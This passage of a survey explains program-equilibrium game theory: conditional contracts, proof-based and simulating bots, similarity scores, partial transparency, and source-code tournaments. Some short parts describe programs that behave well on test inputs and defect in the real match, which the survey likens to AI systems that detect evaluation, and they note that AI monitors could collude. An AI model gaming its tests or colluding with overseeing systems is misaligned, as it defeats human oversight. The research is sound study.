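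In one of their examples, a tax treaty, a state wants to exempt another state's residents from tax if that state does the same under a similar law. It has to define "similar" without an endless chain of laws about laws. Peters and Szentes number all the texts in the language, so that a contract can specify a move for each number the other contract might have. They then construct the reciprocal contract as follows.

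1. Write a template with a blank: "Cooperate if the other contract is the one that results from writing the number ___ into the blanks of the text with that number. Otherwise, defect."
2. The template is itself a text, so it has a number. Call it t.
3. Write t into the template's blank. The result is a complete contract.
4. This contract cooperates with the contract that results from writing t into text t. Text t is the template, so that contract is the one just completed.

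The reciprocal contract thus cooperates only with a copy of itself, as a text-matching program does. When the roles are unequal, such as when one state grants a full exemption and the other a partial one, Peters and Szentes use two contracts that refer to each other.

Every contract in this language specifies a definite move against every other, which avoids the problem of programs that never halt. But, as Fortnow points out, the language also includes contracts that no computer could carry out, such as one whose move depends on the halting problem. A computer could carry out the reciprocal contract, which only has to compare two numbers.

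In the published version of their paper, Peters and Szentes (2012) show that their contracts yield a folk theorem if the players have no private information. When players do have private information, contracts generally support fewer outcomes than a central designer could achieve. Celik and Peters report in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design* that Forges and Peters each extended the theory of conditional contracts to games with private information in 2013.

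Commitments can still help players with private information, because a player's choice of device can convey it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a treasure buried with equal probability at Row's home, at Column's home or at a third place. Each player can tell only whether it is at their own home, and both must go to the right place to dig it up. Without communication, they succeed at most two times in three. They always succeed if a player with the treasure at home chooses a "stubborn" device, which stays there, and a player without it chooses a "flexible" one. A flexible device goes to a stubborn opponent's home, or to the third place if both devices are flexible.

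### Charging for computation time

Tennenholtz had to restrict the programming language to make programs halt. Fortnow allows any program but multiplies the player's payoff by a number δ, slightly below 1, for each step the program takes. A program that never outputs a move earns 0. Fortnow suggests a δ of about 1 − 10⁻¹², so a billion steps reduce the payoff by about 0.1 per cent and a trillion steps reduce it by about 63 per cent.

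Each equilibrium program cooperates in an agreed way if it recognises the other's text. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program to find the opponent's move, then plays whatever is worst for the opponent. A player could make this simulation endless by submitting a program that never halts, but that player would get a payoff of 0.

This punishment can be harsher than Tennenholtz's. Suppose Row and Column each show heads or tails, and Row gets 1 if the coins match while Column gets 1 if they differ. A player who tosses the coin gets 0.5 on average whatever the opponent does, so Tennenholtz's theorem allows only an equal split. Fortnow's players can choose a program at random, but the program cannot use random numbers. The punisher can therefore run a deviating player's program, see which move it makes and choose the move that beats it. The deviating player gets 0, so even a split close to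 0.9 and 0.1 can be an equilibrium.

The method also creates equilibria in games that otherwise have none. In one example, each player names a whole number and the larger number wins $100, or the players split the money if the numbers are equal. Any choice loses to a larger one, so the ordinary game has no equilibrium. In Fortnow's version, two programs that recognise each other both name 1, and each player gets slightly less than $50. If either program faces a different opponent, it runs that opponent's program and names a number one higher than the result.

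Penalising programs for the time they take rules out some outcomes that Tennenholtz allows, in which a player gets exactly the minimax payoff. For example, if Column cooperates with probability one half and Row always cooperates, Row gets only the minimax payoff of 1 before the penalty. Row would do slightly better by submitting the unconditional defector, which spends no time reading the other program.

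| Model | What each player chooses | Why every game has a result | Payoffs that equilibria can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tennenholtz | One program, which may use random numbers | The language has no loops | Independent random moves, down to the minimax payoff |
| Kalai and colleagues | A device, possibly at random | Each device has a response to every other device | Coordinated random moves, down to the minimax payoff |
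| Peters and Szentes | A contract in a formal language | Each contract specifies a move for every number | A folk theorem if there is no private information |
| Fortnow | Any program, possibly at random | A program that never halts earns 0 | Approximately any coordinated random moves, down to what a player with a predictable move can secure |

### Too many equilibria

The folk theorems show that good outcomes are possible, but not that players will reach them. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium in all these models. Duclaux and colleagues prove more generally that if a pair of definite moves is an equilibrium of the original game, the two programs that always make those moves are an equilibrium of the program game. Neither player can gain by submitting a cleverer program, because the other program makes the same move regardless.

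The players also have to settle on the same equilibrium. Suppose Row submits the favoured program from an equilibrium that gives Row 2.4, and Column submits the favoured program from one that gives Column 2.4. Neither program's text matches what the other checks for, so both defect and each player gets 1. Kalai and colleagues compare this to a buyer and a seller in an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if both sign the same one. They think it fairly likely that people will manage this if they can talk, but hard to imagine if they can't.

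A contract can also settle who gets the better role. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a couple must decide who gets custody of a child. If one insists and the other yields, the one who insists gets 3 and the other gets 2. Otherwise, both get 0. Under the contract, each parent writes 1 or 2 in a sealed envelope. If the numbers match, the first parent insists and the second yields; otherwise they swap roles. A parent who picks a number at random gets 2.5 on average, whatever the other writes.

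Programs that respond to behaviour also narrow the choice of equilibria. Against ε-grounded FairBot with an ε of 0.05, a program that always cooperates earns 2, while one that cooperates 60 per cent of the time earns 1.64 because FairBot usually copies its defections. Submitting FairBot therefore gives a selfish opponent a reason to cooperate fully rather than seek the unequal equilibrium. It cannot guarantee this result, since the opponent may have submitted a program that defects against every text except one that accepts the unequal terms.

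The programs also differ in how they treat small departures from cooperation. If an opponent cooperates 95 per cent of the time regardless of the other program's code, FairBot cooperates slightly more than 95 per cent of the time, and both players get about 1.95. DupocBot cannot prove that this opponent will cooperate, so it always defects and the opponent gets 0.05. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld said it is unclear how severely a program should punish an opponent for defecting 5 per cent more often, and that the answer probably depends on the game.

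### Whether different kinds of FairBot cooperate

Players who write their programs independently may choose different methods. One program may run its opponent, while the other searches for proofs. Oesterheld proved in 2022 that such programs can still cooperate.

Suppose Row submits DupocBot and Column submits ε-grounded FairBot. Let d be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with FairBot" and let f be "FairBot cooperates with DupocBot".

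1. If f is provable, then d is true, because DupocBot cooperates when it finds a proof of f.
2. If d is true, then f is true. FairBot either cooperates outright or runs DupocBot and copies its cooperation, so it cooperates whatever its random draw.
3. Peano Arithmetic can prove both of these facts from the code. Together, they show that if f is provable, then f is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves f.
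5. DupocBot finds the proof and cooperates. FairBot therefore cooperates too.

FairBot's simulation of DupocBot does not lead to an endless chain of calls, because DupocBot never runs FairBot.

The proof must account for FairBot's random numbers, which are not part of ordinary arithmetic. Oesterheld treats them as an infinite string of zeros and ones that the program receives as input. If ε is 1/16, FairBot cooperates outright when the first four digits are zero. The proof system only has to check two cases, strings that begin with four zeros and strings that do not, and FairBot cooperates with DupocBot in both.

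CIMCIC looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies its opponent's. Step 2 still holds if CIMCIC replaces DupocBot, and it is exactly the statement that CIMCIC has to prove. CIMCIC therefore cooperates with FairBot, and the proof of this doesn't require Löb's theorem.

The original PrudentBot cooperates only with opponents that defect against the unconditional defector, so it would defect against FairBot, which cooperates with the defector with probability ε. Oesterheld's version relaxes this condition slightly, requiring a proof that the opponent defects against the defector with probability at least θ. It cooperates with FairBot if θ is at most 1 − ε, which is 0.95 when ε is 0.05.

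With that condition, DupocBot, CIMCIC, PrudentBot and FairBot all cooperate with one another. Every pair of them is also a program equilibrium if ε is above zero and at most the limit for two copies of FairBot, which is 1/2 with the usual payoffs. This is because no opponent can do better than mutual cooperation against any of the four.

The proofs assume that programs can search for proofs of any length. Oesterheld considers this assumption unimportant for DupocBot, which also works with a length limit if the limit is high enough. The assumption matters more for PrudentBot, which may defect even against its own copy if the proof that a search fails is longer than its limit.

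Unlike users of text matching, authors who choose from these four programs do not have to agree on a text or a method. But they must all aim for full cooperation, and the theorem gives a player no reason to expect the opponent to choose from this group.

### Which equilibria a population reaches

Duclaux and colleagues studied which programs players might end up with by working out every equilibrium among a fixed library of eight programs. The library contains an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot and four programs that run their opponents against other programs: TitForTatBot, DBot, OBot and EBot. The payoffs are 3 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection and −1 for being exploited.

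A player may choose among the programs at random, so the equilibria include probabilities. Duclaux and colleagues list 21 extreme equilibria, which are like the corners of a shape. All the other equilibria are mixtures of these corners. They fall into three groups:

- In 16 of them, both players always cooperate and get 2.
- In one, both cooperate with probability 11/18, or about 61 per cent of the time, and each gets 1.5.
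- In four, both always defect and get 0.

In the partly cooperative equilibrium, each player submits the unconditional cooperator with probability 1/2, OBot with probability 1/3 and EBot with probability 1/6. OBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with both the unconditional cooperator and the unconditional defector, and EBot exploits unconditional cooperators. The table gives the payoff of the program in each row.

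| | Against the cooperator (1/2) | Against OBot (1/3) | Against EBot (1/6) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unconditional cooperator** | 2 | 2 | −1 | 1.5 |
| **OBot** | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| **EBot** | 3 | −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

No other program in the library averages more than 1.5 against this mixture, so neither player gains by switching.

The fully cooperative equilibria use only DupocBot, the unconditional cooperator and TitForTatBot. DupocBot is the only program that appears in all of them, always with a probability of at least 1/9. Without it, other programs could profit by exploiting the other two. The unconditional defector earns 3 against the unconditional cooperator and 0 against DupocBot, so when only the cooperator and DupocBot are mixed, the cooperator's share can be at most 2/3. Above that, defecting would earn more than the 2 from mutual cooperation. OBot exploits TitForTatBot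 in the same way, which limits TitForTatBot's share to 2/3 when it is mixed with DupocBot.

Duclaux and colleagues then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those that earn more than average become more common. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and every one ended in full cooperation. All three cooperative programs survived in 955 of them. DupocBot survived in every population, with a final share between 15 and 100 per cent.

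Mutual defection is an equilibrium, but DupocBot can invade a population of unconditional defectors. DupocBot and the defectors all get 0 from each defector they play, but DupocBot also gets 2 from each copy of itself. It therefore earns slightly more than the defectors and spreads. Howard's MIRROR had the same advantage in his imaginary tournament.

Once all the surviving programs cooperate, they each earn 2 and their shares stop changing. But some of these populations are easier to invade than others. DBot, EBot and the unconditional defector can all invade a population of unconditional cooperators, and OBot can invade a population of TitForTatBots. No program in the library earns more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot itself does.

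### How much the result depends on the library

Duclaux and colleagues repeated the study with three other libraries. Each had the same three groups of equilibria: full cooperation, 11/18 and full defection.

| Programs in the library | Extreme equilibria | Populations that reached full cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| Seven: the original eight without CupodBot | 21 | 100% |
| Eight: the original library | 21 | 100% |
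| Ten: with CupodTrollBot and DupocTrollBot added | 35 | 97.5% |
| Twelve: with CIMCIC and DIMDID added as well | 69 | 100% |

The ten-program library includes DupocTrollBot, which is designed to hurt DupocBot. It defects against DupocBot and cooperates with every other program, including the unconditional defector, which scores 3 against it. DupocTrollBot can make DupocBot rare before dying out. When DupocBot is rare, it seldom meets copies of itself, so it recovers very slowly, and 23 populations were still at full defection when the simulation ended. CIMCIC solves this problem in the twelve-program library because it plays like DupocBot against the original eight programs, but DupocTrollBot cooperates with it.

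The results so far assume that proofs that a search fails do not fit within DupocBot's budget. In the original library, this assumption affects DupocBot's games against DBot and EBot. If such proofs do fit, DupocBot cooperates with both programs, two more partly cooperative equilibria appear, and 959 of the 1,000 populations reach full cooperation. The other 41 are still at full defection at the end.

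All four libraries contain DupocBot, and the result depends on this. Without it, the other seven of the original eight programs have no fully cooperative equilibrium. For example, a mixture of unconditional cooperators and TitForTatBots is not an equilibrium, because OBot earns 2 against the cooperators and 3 against the TitForTatBots. If there are no TitForTatBots, the unconditional defector earns 3. The other combinations that might cooperate fully also let some program earn more than 2.

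Like DupocBot, a text-matching program would restore full cooperation as an equilibrium, since two copies get 2 each and any other program gets at most 0 against a copy. So would any other unexploitable program that cooperates with its own copy.

Whether the other cooperators survive also depends on which programs are in the library, and none of the four libraries includes PrudentBot. If its proofs fit within its budget, PrudentBot gets 3 from each unconditional cooperator, 2 from each DupocBot and 0 from each TitForTatBot. It would then earn more than 2, the payoff for mutual cooperation, in any fully cooperative population with more than twice as many unconditional cooperators as TitForTatBots.

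## When the opponent can be read only in part

Text matching and proof search both need the opponent's full source code. A program's owner may publish only some of the code, or let others test the program without seeing any of its code. Cooperation is still possible in these cases, because the opponent does not have to notice every defection. With the usual payoffs, a player who defects against a cooperator gains 1 point if the opponent fails to notice, and loses 1 point if the opponent responds by defecting too. Defecting therefore raises the player's expected score only if the opponent notices less than half the time.

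*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) uses this idea to explain why people in experiments often cooperate even though defecting dominates. Players who think their intentions may show have a selfish reason to cooperate. If they doubt that the other player will cooperate, the chance of detection must be above one half for cooperating to be better. Suppose Row expects Column to cooperate with probability 0.8, and thinks that Column would notice a planned defection with probability α and then defect too. Row's expected payoff is 1.6 from cooperating and 2.6 − 1.6α from defecting, so cooperating is better only if α is above 0.625.

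### Gauthier's condition

Gauthier's translucent players sometimes misread each other, and he gives a condition for how accurately they must read each other for conditional cooperation to do better than defection. Let p be the chance that two conditional cooperators recognise each other and cooperate, and let q be the chance that a defector exploits a conditional cooperator. Let r be the share of conditional cooperators in the population. In all other encounters, both players defect and each gets 1.

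- A conditional cooperator meets another with probability r. With probability p, they cooperate and get 2 instead of 1, which adds rp to the average payoff.
- A conditional cooperator meets a defector with probability 1 − r. With probability q, it gets 0 instead of 1, which subtracts (1 − r)q.
- A defector meets a conditional cooperator with probability r. With probability q, it gets 3 instead of 1, which adds 2rq.

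The conditional cooperator therefore averages 1 + rp − (1 − r)q, and the defector averages 1 + 2rq. The conditional cooperator does better if rp is greater than (1 + r)q, or

p/q > (1 + r)/r.

If half the population are conditional cooperators, p must be more than three times q. If only a tenth are, p must be more than 11 times q, because a conditional cooperator then meets many defectors and few partners. Even if nearly everyone is a conditional cooperator, p must still be at least about twice q.

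The formula assumes that two conditional cooperators either both cooperate or both defect, but one may recognise the other and cooperate while the other mistakenly defects. *Constrained maximization reconsidered* (Franssen 1994) refines Gauthier's argument to allow for this accidental exploitation. With the usual payoffs, the player who defects gets 3 and the other gets 0. Their average of 1.5 is better than the payoff from mutual defection.

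Suppose each conditional cooperator judges its opponent independently and is equally reliable at recognising conditional cooperators and defectors. If half the population are conditional cooperators, they do better than defectors when they judge correctly more than 75 per cent of the time. If a mistake by either of two conditional cooperators led both to defect, the threshold would be about 79 per cent.

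Franssen also objects that Gauthier's argument fails as an account of strategic choice. It arguably applies only to a single newcomer in a population that follows fixed rules. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.2, for example, the newcomer should be a conditional cooperator if more than a third of the others are, and a defector if fewer are. Rational players who all choose at once cannot take that share as given, since it depends on their choices. Universal defection remains an equilibrium however well the players read each other.

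### A score for similarity

In Gauthier's formula, the chances of recognition are fixed. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) let these chances depend on the programs the players submit. Each program receives only a score for how different the two programs are. A trusted mediator might supply the score, or the players might know that their programs came from the same code base.

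In the simplest version, each player submits a number called a threshold. Each program's score is the distance between the two thresholds plus its own random error. The program cooperates if its score is no higher than its threshold, and otherwise defects.

Suppose the errors are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If both players submit a threshold of 1, their scores never exceed it, so both always cooperate and get 2. Row might try to defect occasionally by submitting 0.8 instead.

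1. The thresholds are now 0.2 apart, so each score lies between 0.2 and 1.2.
2. Row's program cooperates if its score is at most 0.8, which happens 60 per cent of the time.
3. Column's program cooperates if its score is at most 1, which happens 80 per cent of the time.
4. Row gains 1 point from each of its own defections and loses 2 from each of Column's. The average gain of 0.4 cancels the average loss of 0.4, so Row still gets 2.

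Row has no reason to switch, and the two thresholds of 1 are an equilibrium. If mutual cooperation gave each player 3 and exploiting the other gave 4, Row would lose 0.2 by switching. Any other shared threshold between 0 and 1 is also an equilibrium. At 0.5, for instance, each program cooperates half the time and each player gets 1.5. If both thresholds are zero or less, both programs defect.

The distribution of the errors also matters. If they follow a bell curve and the payoffs are the usual ones, two copies can cooperate at most half the time in equilibrium, because they must share a threshold at or below the most common error. If the shared threshold were higher, either player could gain by lowering their own slightly, since this would raise their own defections by more than twice as much as the opponent's.

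Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure of difference can support any outcome that gives both players at least their minimax payoffs. Their proof uses a measure that assigns 0 to one chosen pair of programs and 1 to every other pair. This is again text matching, but whoever supplies the score makes the comparison.

More natural measures narrow the choice of equilibria. Suppose the measure treats the players alike, copies get the lowest scores, and a program can look very different without revealing what it will do. Then, in the prisoner's dilemma, the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both of them. If one player got less, that player could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. Such a measure rules out the unequal split in which Row gets 1.2 and Column gets 2.4.

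Oesterheld and colleagues also tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate this way. They used a more complicated dilemma in which the payoff is −1 for mutual cooperation and −5 for mutual defection. Two networks took turns learning the best response to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection. The researchers then trained each network beforehand to do well against both its own copy and random opponents. With this training, 26 of 28 runs reached a partly cooperative equilibrium, and the average payoff across all 28 was about −2.77. The pretrained networks started out cooperating almost fully but unlearned some of this while training against each other.

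Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine large language models similarity scores in the one-shot dilemma. Six models always defected at a score of 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, switching to full cooperation between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o mixed the two moves throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher scores.

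The cooperating models often treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. Kundu and colleagues turn this into an equilibrium concept, in which a player who considers changing moves expects the opponent to make the same change with probability b. With the usual payoffs, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if b is at least 1/2.

This reasoning is controversial because one model's choice is evidence about the other's but does not cause it. Players who submit programs avoid the controversy, since changing a program changes the score that the opponent receives, provided the score measures something about the program. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to random scores.

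### Changes that the opponent cannot see

An opponent can deter a player from defecting only if it detects some sign of the switch to defection. Duclaux and colleagues made this precise in a general model of partial transparency. Each program receives a belief about its opponent, a list of probabilities for the programs the opponent may have submitted. The belief depends on the opponent's actual program but may not identify it.

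A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change their program's move without changing what the opponent sees. More exactly, for every program they might submit, every belief it might receive and every move, some program looks the same to the opponent and makes that move when it receives that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations and neither randomises over programs, the only equilibrium outcomes are the original game's equilibria without randomisation.

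1. Suppose that Row's program A and Column's program B are an equilibrium, and that they make the moves a and b.
2. Let x be Row's best reply to b in the original game.
3. By assumption, Row can replace A with a program that looks the same to Column's program and plays x when it receives its belief about B.
4. B receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b. Row now gets the payoff for x against b.
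5. Row cannot gain by switching programs, because A and B are an equilibrium. So a must already be as good a reply to b as x is.
6. The same argument applies to Column, so a and b are an equilibrium of the original game.

Conversely, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium outcome here, as it is under full transparency. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual defection remains.

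Testing a program is a practical example. Suppose Column's program has only the results of running Row's program on ten test inputs. Row can write a program that gives the same ten answers as DupocBot and defects on every other input. If the real match is not among the tests, Row's program defects in it, and Row gets 3 if Column's program cooperates based on the test results. The tests can deter Row only if Row's program cannot distinguish them from the real match. Duclaux and colleagues note the same problem with AI systems that detect when they are being evaluated.

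With two possible moves, deviations are undetectable only if every program looks the same to the opponent as at least one other. If there are eight programs, the opponent can then distinguish at most four groups. Under full transparency, the opponent can tell every program apart, so the theorem does not apply. The theorem does not guarantee cooperation whenever changes are visible, because an opponent who can see a change may still ignore it.

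### Cooperating on the strength of a belief

To study the cases in between, Duclaux and colleagues adapted their original library of eight programs to act on beliefs. An adapted program works out which possible opponents it would cooperate with under full transparency. It then adds up the probabilities of those opponents and cooperates if the total reaches a set level, called the program's caution.

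Suppose DupocBot believes its opponent is the unconditional cooperator with 50 per cent probability, a copy of itself with 35 per cent and the unconditional defector with 15 per cent. It would cooperate with the first two, which total 85 per cent, so it cooperates if its caution is 0.8 and defects if it is 0.9. DupocBot can now be exploited, because it may cooperate when the actual opponent is the defector.

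In the simulations, a belief gives the most weight to the opponent's actual program and less to programs that are further from it. Duclaux and colleagues measured distance in two ways. The behavioural measure counts the programs in the library against which two programs make different moves. The syntactic measure counts the edits needed to turn the structure of one program's code into the other's, relative to the size of the larger program. The two unconditional programs are as far apart as possible in behaviour, although their code differs by only one symbol.

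Transparency is the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal drawn from the belief removes on average. At a transparency of 0 the signal reveals nothing, and at 1 it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.48 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among three equally likely programs.

The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is an equilibrium. The researchers tested transparency in steps of 0.01, with payoffs of 3, 2, 0 and −1.

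| Caution | Behavioural measure | Syntactic measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The change at each threshold is abrupt. At caution 0.8 on the behavioural measure, mutual defection is the only equilibrium outcome when transparency is 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation also becomes an equilibrium, and every simulated population reaches it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency, but no simulated population ends there once transparency reaches the threshold.

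This jump comes from how DupocBot treats TitForTatBot, which copies its opponent's move against the unconditional cooperator. At a transparency of 0.48, a belief about TitForTatBot assigns a probability of about 65 per cent to TitForTatBot itself, 11 per cent to DupocBot and 4 per cent to the unconditional cooperator. DupocBot would cooperate with all three, and their unrounded probabilities total just over 80 per cent, so it cooperates with TitForTatBot, and two copies of TitForTatBot are an equilibrium. At 0.47, the total is just under 80 per cent, so DupocBot defects while TitForTatBot still cooperates with it, and a player can gain by switching from TitForTatBot to DupocBot.

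Having less information about the opponent can even protect a program from exploitation. Under full transparency, OBot exploits TitForTatBot. But OBot makes the same move as the unconditional defector against seven of the eight programs, so at a transparency of 0.48, a program facing OBot gives substantial probability to its being the defector. TitForTatBot is then not sure enough of OBot to cooperate with it.

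At caution 1, a program cooperates only if it would cooperate with every opponent to which its belief assigns some probability. Below full transparency, every belief assigns some probability to all eight programs. Each conditional program in the library defects against at least one of them, so it always defects under these conditions.

Below the thresholds, populations nearly always end in mutual defection. The exceptions are three narrow ranges of low transparency on the behavioural measure, such as 0.13 to 0.15 at caution 0.8. In these ranges, populations cycle among CupodBot, DupocBot, EBot and TitForTatBot, and both players cooperate in about a fifth of encounters over the long run.

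Duclaux and colleagues take these results as a warning that AI systems meant to check one another could use the same kind of information to collude.

Eight small programs are enough to show that cooperation does not need full transparency, but not how much transparency other programs would need. A score of 0.48 means that a program has removed about half its uncertainty about which of eight known programs it faces, whereas a real opponent might have submitted a program that is not among the eight. All the programs in a simulation are also equally cautious, so a player cannot gain an advantage by choosing a different level of caution.

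The single threshold also depends on the assumption that proofs of a failed search do not fit within DupocBot's budget. If they do fit, high transparency still leads to full cooperation. But at the higher caution levels, cooperative equilibria also appear in some ranges of low transparency, disappear as transparency rises, and return when it rises further.

### Paying to simulate the opponent

A player may be able to get complete information about an opponent, but only by giving up some payoff. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which one player can make this trade to learn the other's move before choosing.

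In the paper's main example, Alice has $100,000 and is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage it. If the assistant cooperates, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If it defects, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If Alice walks away, neither gains anything. Without simulation, the assistant would probably defect, so Alice walks away.

Bobble then shares some of the assistant's code, which allows Alice to pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and find out what it will do. The assistant cannot react to being simulated. Some defection remains, because if Bobble always cooperated, Alice would save the fee and trust the assistant without checking, and Bobble could then profit by defecting. Instead, there is an equilibrium in which both choose at random.

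- Bobble defects 7 per cent of the time. Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in those cases, or $7,000 on average. This equals the fee, so she does equally well by simulating or by trusting blindly.
- Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and trusts blindly with probability 1/6. Bobble gets $25,000 by cooperating. By defecting, it gets $150,000 one time in six, which also averages $25,000.

Alice averages $16,250 and Bobble $25,000, so both do better than when Alice walks away. The old equilibrium, in which Bobble usually defects and Alice walks away without simulating, also remains.

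If the fee falls to $3,000, Alice still simulates with probability 5/6, because that probability depends on Bobble's payoffs. Bobble defects only 3 per cent of the time, and Alice's average payoff rises to $21,250. If the fee is above $20,000, simulation is worth buying only if Bobble defects more than 20 per cent of the time. Alice would rather walk away than accept that risk, so only the old equilibrium remains. If a subsidy more than covered the fee, Alice would always simulate and Bobble would always cooperate.

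In other games, the option to simulate can harm the player who has it. Kovařík and colleagues describe a game in which Row gets 2 and Column gets 1 without simulation. If a subsidy leads Row to simulate every time, Column can commit to a different move and get 2, leaving Row with 1 plus the subsidy. Simulation can harm both players if their cooperation depends on keeping the simulated player's choice private.

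The option to simulate the opponent changes nothing in the plain prisoner's dilemma. Kovařík and colleagues assume that a player who simulates always chooses the best reply to the move they discover. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so no player would give up any payoff to learn which one is coming. Alice's problem is easier because her best reply to a cooperative assistant is to trust it. FairBot can use simulation to sustain cooperation in the dilemma only because its code commits it to copying the move it finds.

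## Tournaments and experiments with programs that read each other

Most programs that people submit to prisoner's dilemma tournaments with visible source code are simpler than the programs in the theorems. Alex Mennen's *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results* (2013) lists the scores of 21 programs by readers of the online forum LessWrong. The three highest-scoring programs ignored their opponents' code and chose their moves at random.

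### A one-shot tournament

Each entrant submitted one function in the programming language Scheme. The function received the opponent's source code and had ten seconds to output C or D. Every program played every other program once, and the entrant with the highest total won half a bitcoin. If a program crashed, ran out of time or output anything else, its author got the payoff for cooperating, while the opponent got the payoff for facing a defector. A program therefore always earned less by failing in one of these ways than by defecting, and it earned no more by making its opponent fail than by making it defect.

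Margaret Sy won with 39 points, using a program that defected 80 per cent of the time. Each pair of programs played only once, so the scores depended a lot on chance. Three entrants submitted the same program, which always cooperated, and they scored 24, 26 and 28. A reader of Mennen's post reran the tournament 100 times and averaged the scores, which changed the order at the top. The table shows some of the entries.

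| Entrant | What the program did | Mennen's run | Average of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Quinn** | Cooperated with unconditional cooperators, otherwise waited nine seconds and defected | 33 | 37.1 |
| **selbram** | Simulated its opponents but ended up defecting against all of them | 34 | 36.2 |
| **Margaret Sy** | Defected at random 80% of the time | 39 | 35.0 |
| **THE BLACK KNIGHT** | Defected at random half the time | 36 | 32.5 |
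| **rpglover64** | Defected at random half the time | 38 | 32.0 |
| **Three entrants** | Always cooperated | 24, 26, 28 | 26.1 each |

The sample entry in the rules ran its opponent against an unconditional cooperator and copied the result, as TitForTatBot does. Quinn's program exploits this by cooperating in the test and then defecting in the actual game, so it gets a payoff of 3.

The program by selbram was an attempt at a reciprocal cooperator. It was a matcher with an extra check meant to make it defect against opponents that did not really simulate it. But selbram had expected many more matchers, and in Mennen's run the program had no opponent to cooperate with.

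Defecting scored well because so few opponents responded to it. With the usual payoffs, always cooperating outscores always defecting only if more than half the opponents are programs that match their opponent's move. In this tournament, four programs moved at random and three always cooperated. Of the programs that cooperated with selbram's program, all but two would have cooperated with an unconditional defector every time.

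### How the entrants avoided endless simulation

Some entrants never ran the opponent's code, and others ran it only against a fixed program such as the unconditional cooperator. Entrants who wanted their program to match the opponent's move had to prevent the two programs from simulating each other forever. One method was to use a counter. The program gives the simulated opponent a copy of itself with the counter lowered by one, and a copy whose counter has reached zero cooperates without running a simulation. The other method was to stop at random, so that at each step the program has a small probability of cooperating without running a simulation. A participant proposed a program of this kind in the discussion before the deadline, and Oesterheld analysed it five years later as ε-grounded FairBot.

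The four longest programs also ran simulations in separate threads with a timer, so that they could give up on a slow opponent. Quinn's nine-second wait was aimed at simulators without a timer. An opponent that ran Quinn's program twice needed 18 seconds, exceeded the time limit and got 0 points instead of the 1 for mutual defection, though Quinn gained no points from this.

Another entrant tried to tell simulations from the real game by the length of the opponent's text. When a program reproduces its own text, the first copy often differs slightly from the original, and later copies are identical to the first. If the length changed from one copy to the next, the opponent's text was probably the original and the game was real, so the entrant's program defected. If the length stayed the same, the program was probably in a simulation, so it cooperated. This method fails against a program that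 passes on an exact copy of itself. In the tournament, it worked mostly against simpler programs that tested their opponents against an unconditional cooperator.

Some programs only searched the opponent's text for certain words. In the interview with Filan, Oesterheld recalled that the winner of this early tournament contained such words and defected anyway. Mennen's results do not support this claim about the winner, but they include a similar case. The last-placed program cooperated with selbram's because it found the word "quine" (a program that reproduces its own text), and it scored 0 in that match.

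One entrant started from a version of PrudentBot that used simulation instead of proofs, but removed the check that the opponent defects against an unconditional defector. The check would have made the program exploit unconditional cooperators, and the entrant feared that other programs would defect in return. The entrant regretted removing it after learning that the tournament included three unconditional cooperators. The tournament did not really test the change, because the program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that ran other code.

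In a 2014 tournament, programs could run their opponents' code but not read it, so they could not search it for particular words. Eleven programs played matches of 100 rounds. The two that shared first place simulated their opponents to judge whether they would punish a defection, and generally cooperated with those that would.

### A tournament of very short programs

*Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* records a later tournament that Isaac King ran on Manifold, a website where users bet on future events. Entrants wrote JavaScript programs of at most 240 characters. Each program received its own code, the opponent's code, the history of the match and a function for running other programs. Each match lasted a random number of rounds between 1 and 100, and a program's score was its average payoff per round.

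A program that made an error or took longer than one second was disqualified from the whole tournament. Of the 62 submissions, 42 remained. King excluded eight at the start, mostly for modifying the tournament software's variables, and removed twelve more as they failed, eight of them for syntax errors.

An entrant called Multicore won with 85 points. Each program would have scored 84 if all had always cooperated, and 42 if all had defected. Tit-for-tat came tenth with 66, the unconditional defector scored 57, and the unconditional cooperator came last with 42.

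1. It runs the opponent's program to find its move in the current round.
2. It runs the opponent on an invented history in which Multicore's program has just defected.
3. It runs the opponent again on a history with a second defection.
4. If the three results are C, D and D, it plays tit-for-tat. Otherwise, it defects.

An opponent passes only if it is about to cooperate and would retaliate against a defection. This test separates conditional from unconditional cooperators, as Danielson wanted, which is very hard to do in a one-shot game. In a repeated game, a program can test for retaliation by running the opponent's code on an invented history in which the program has defected.

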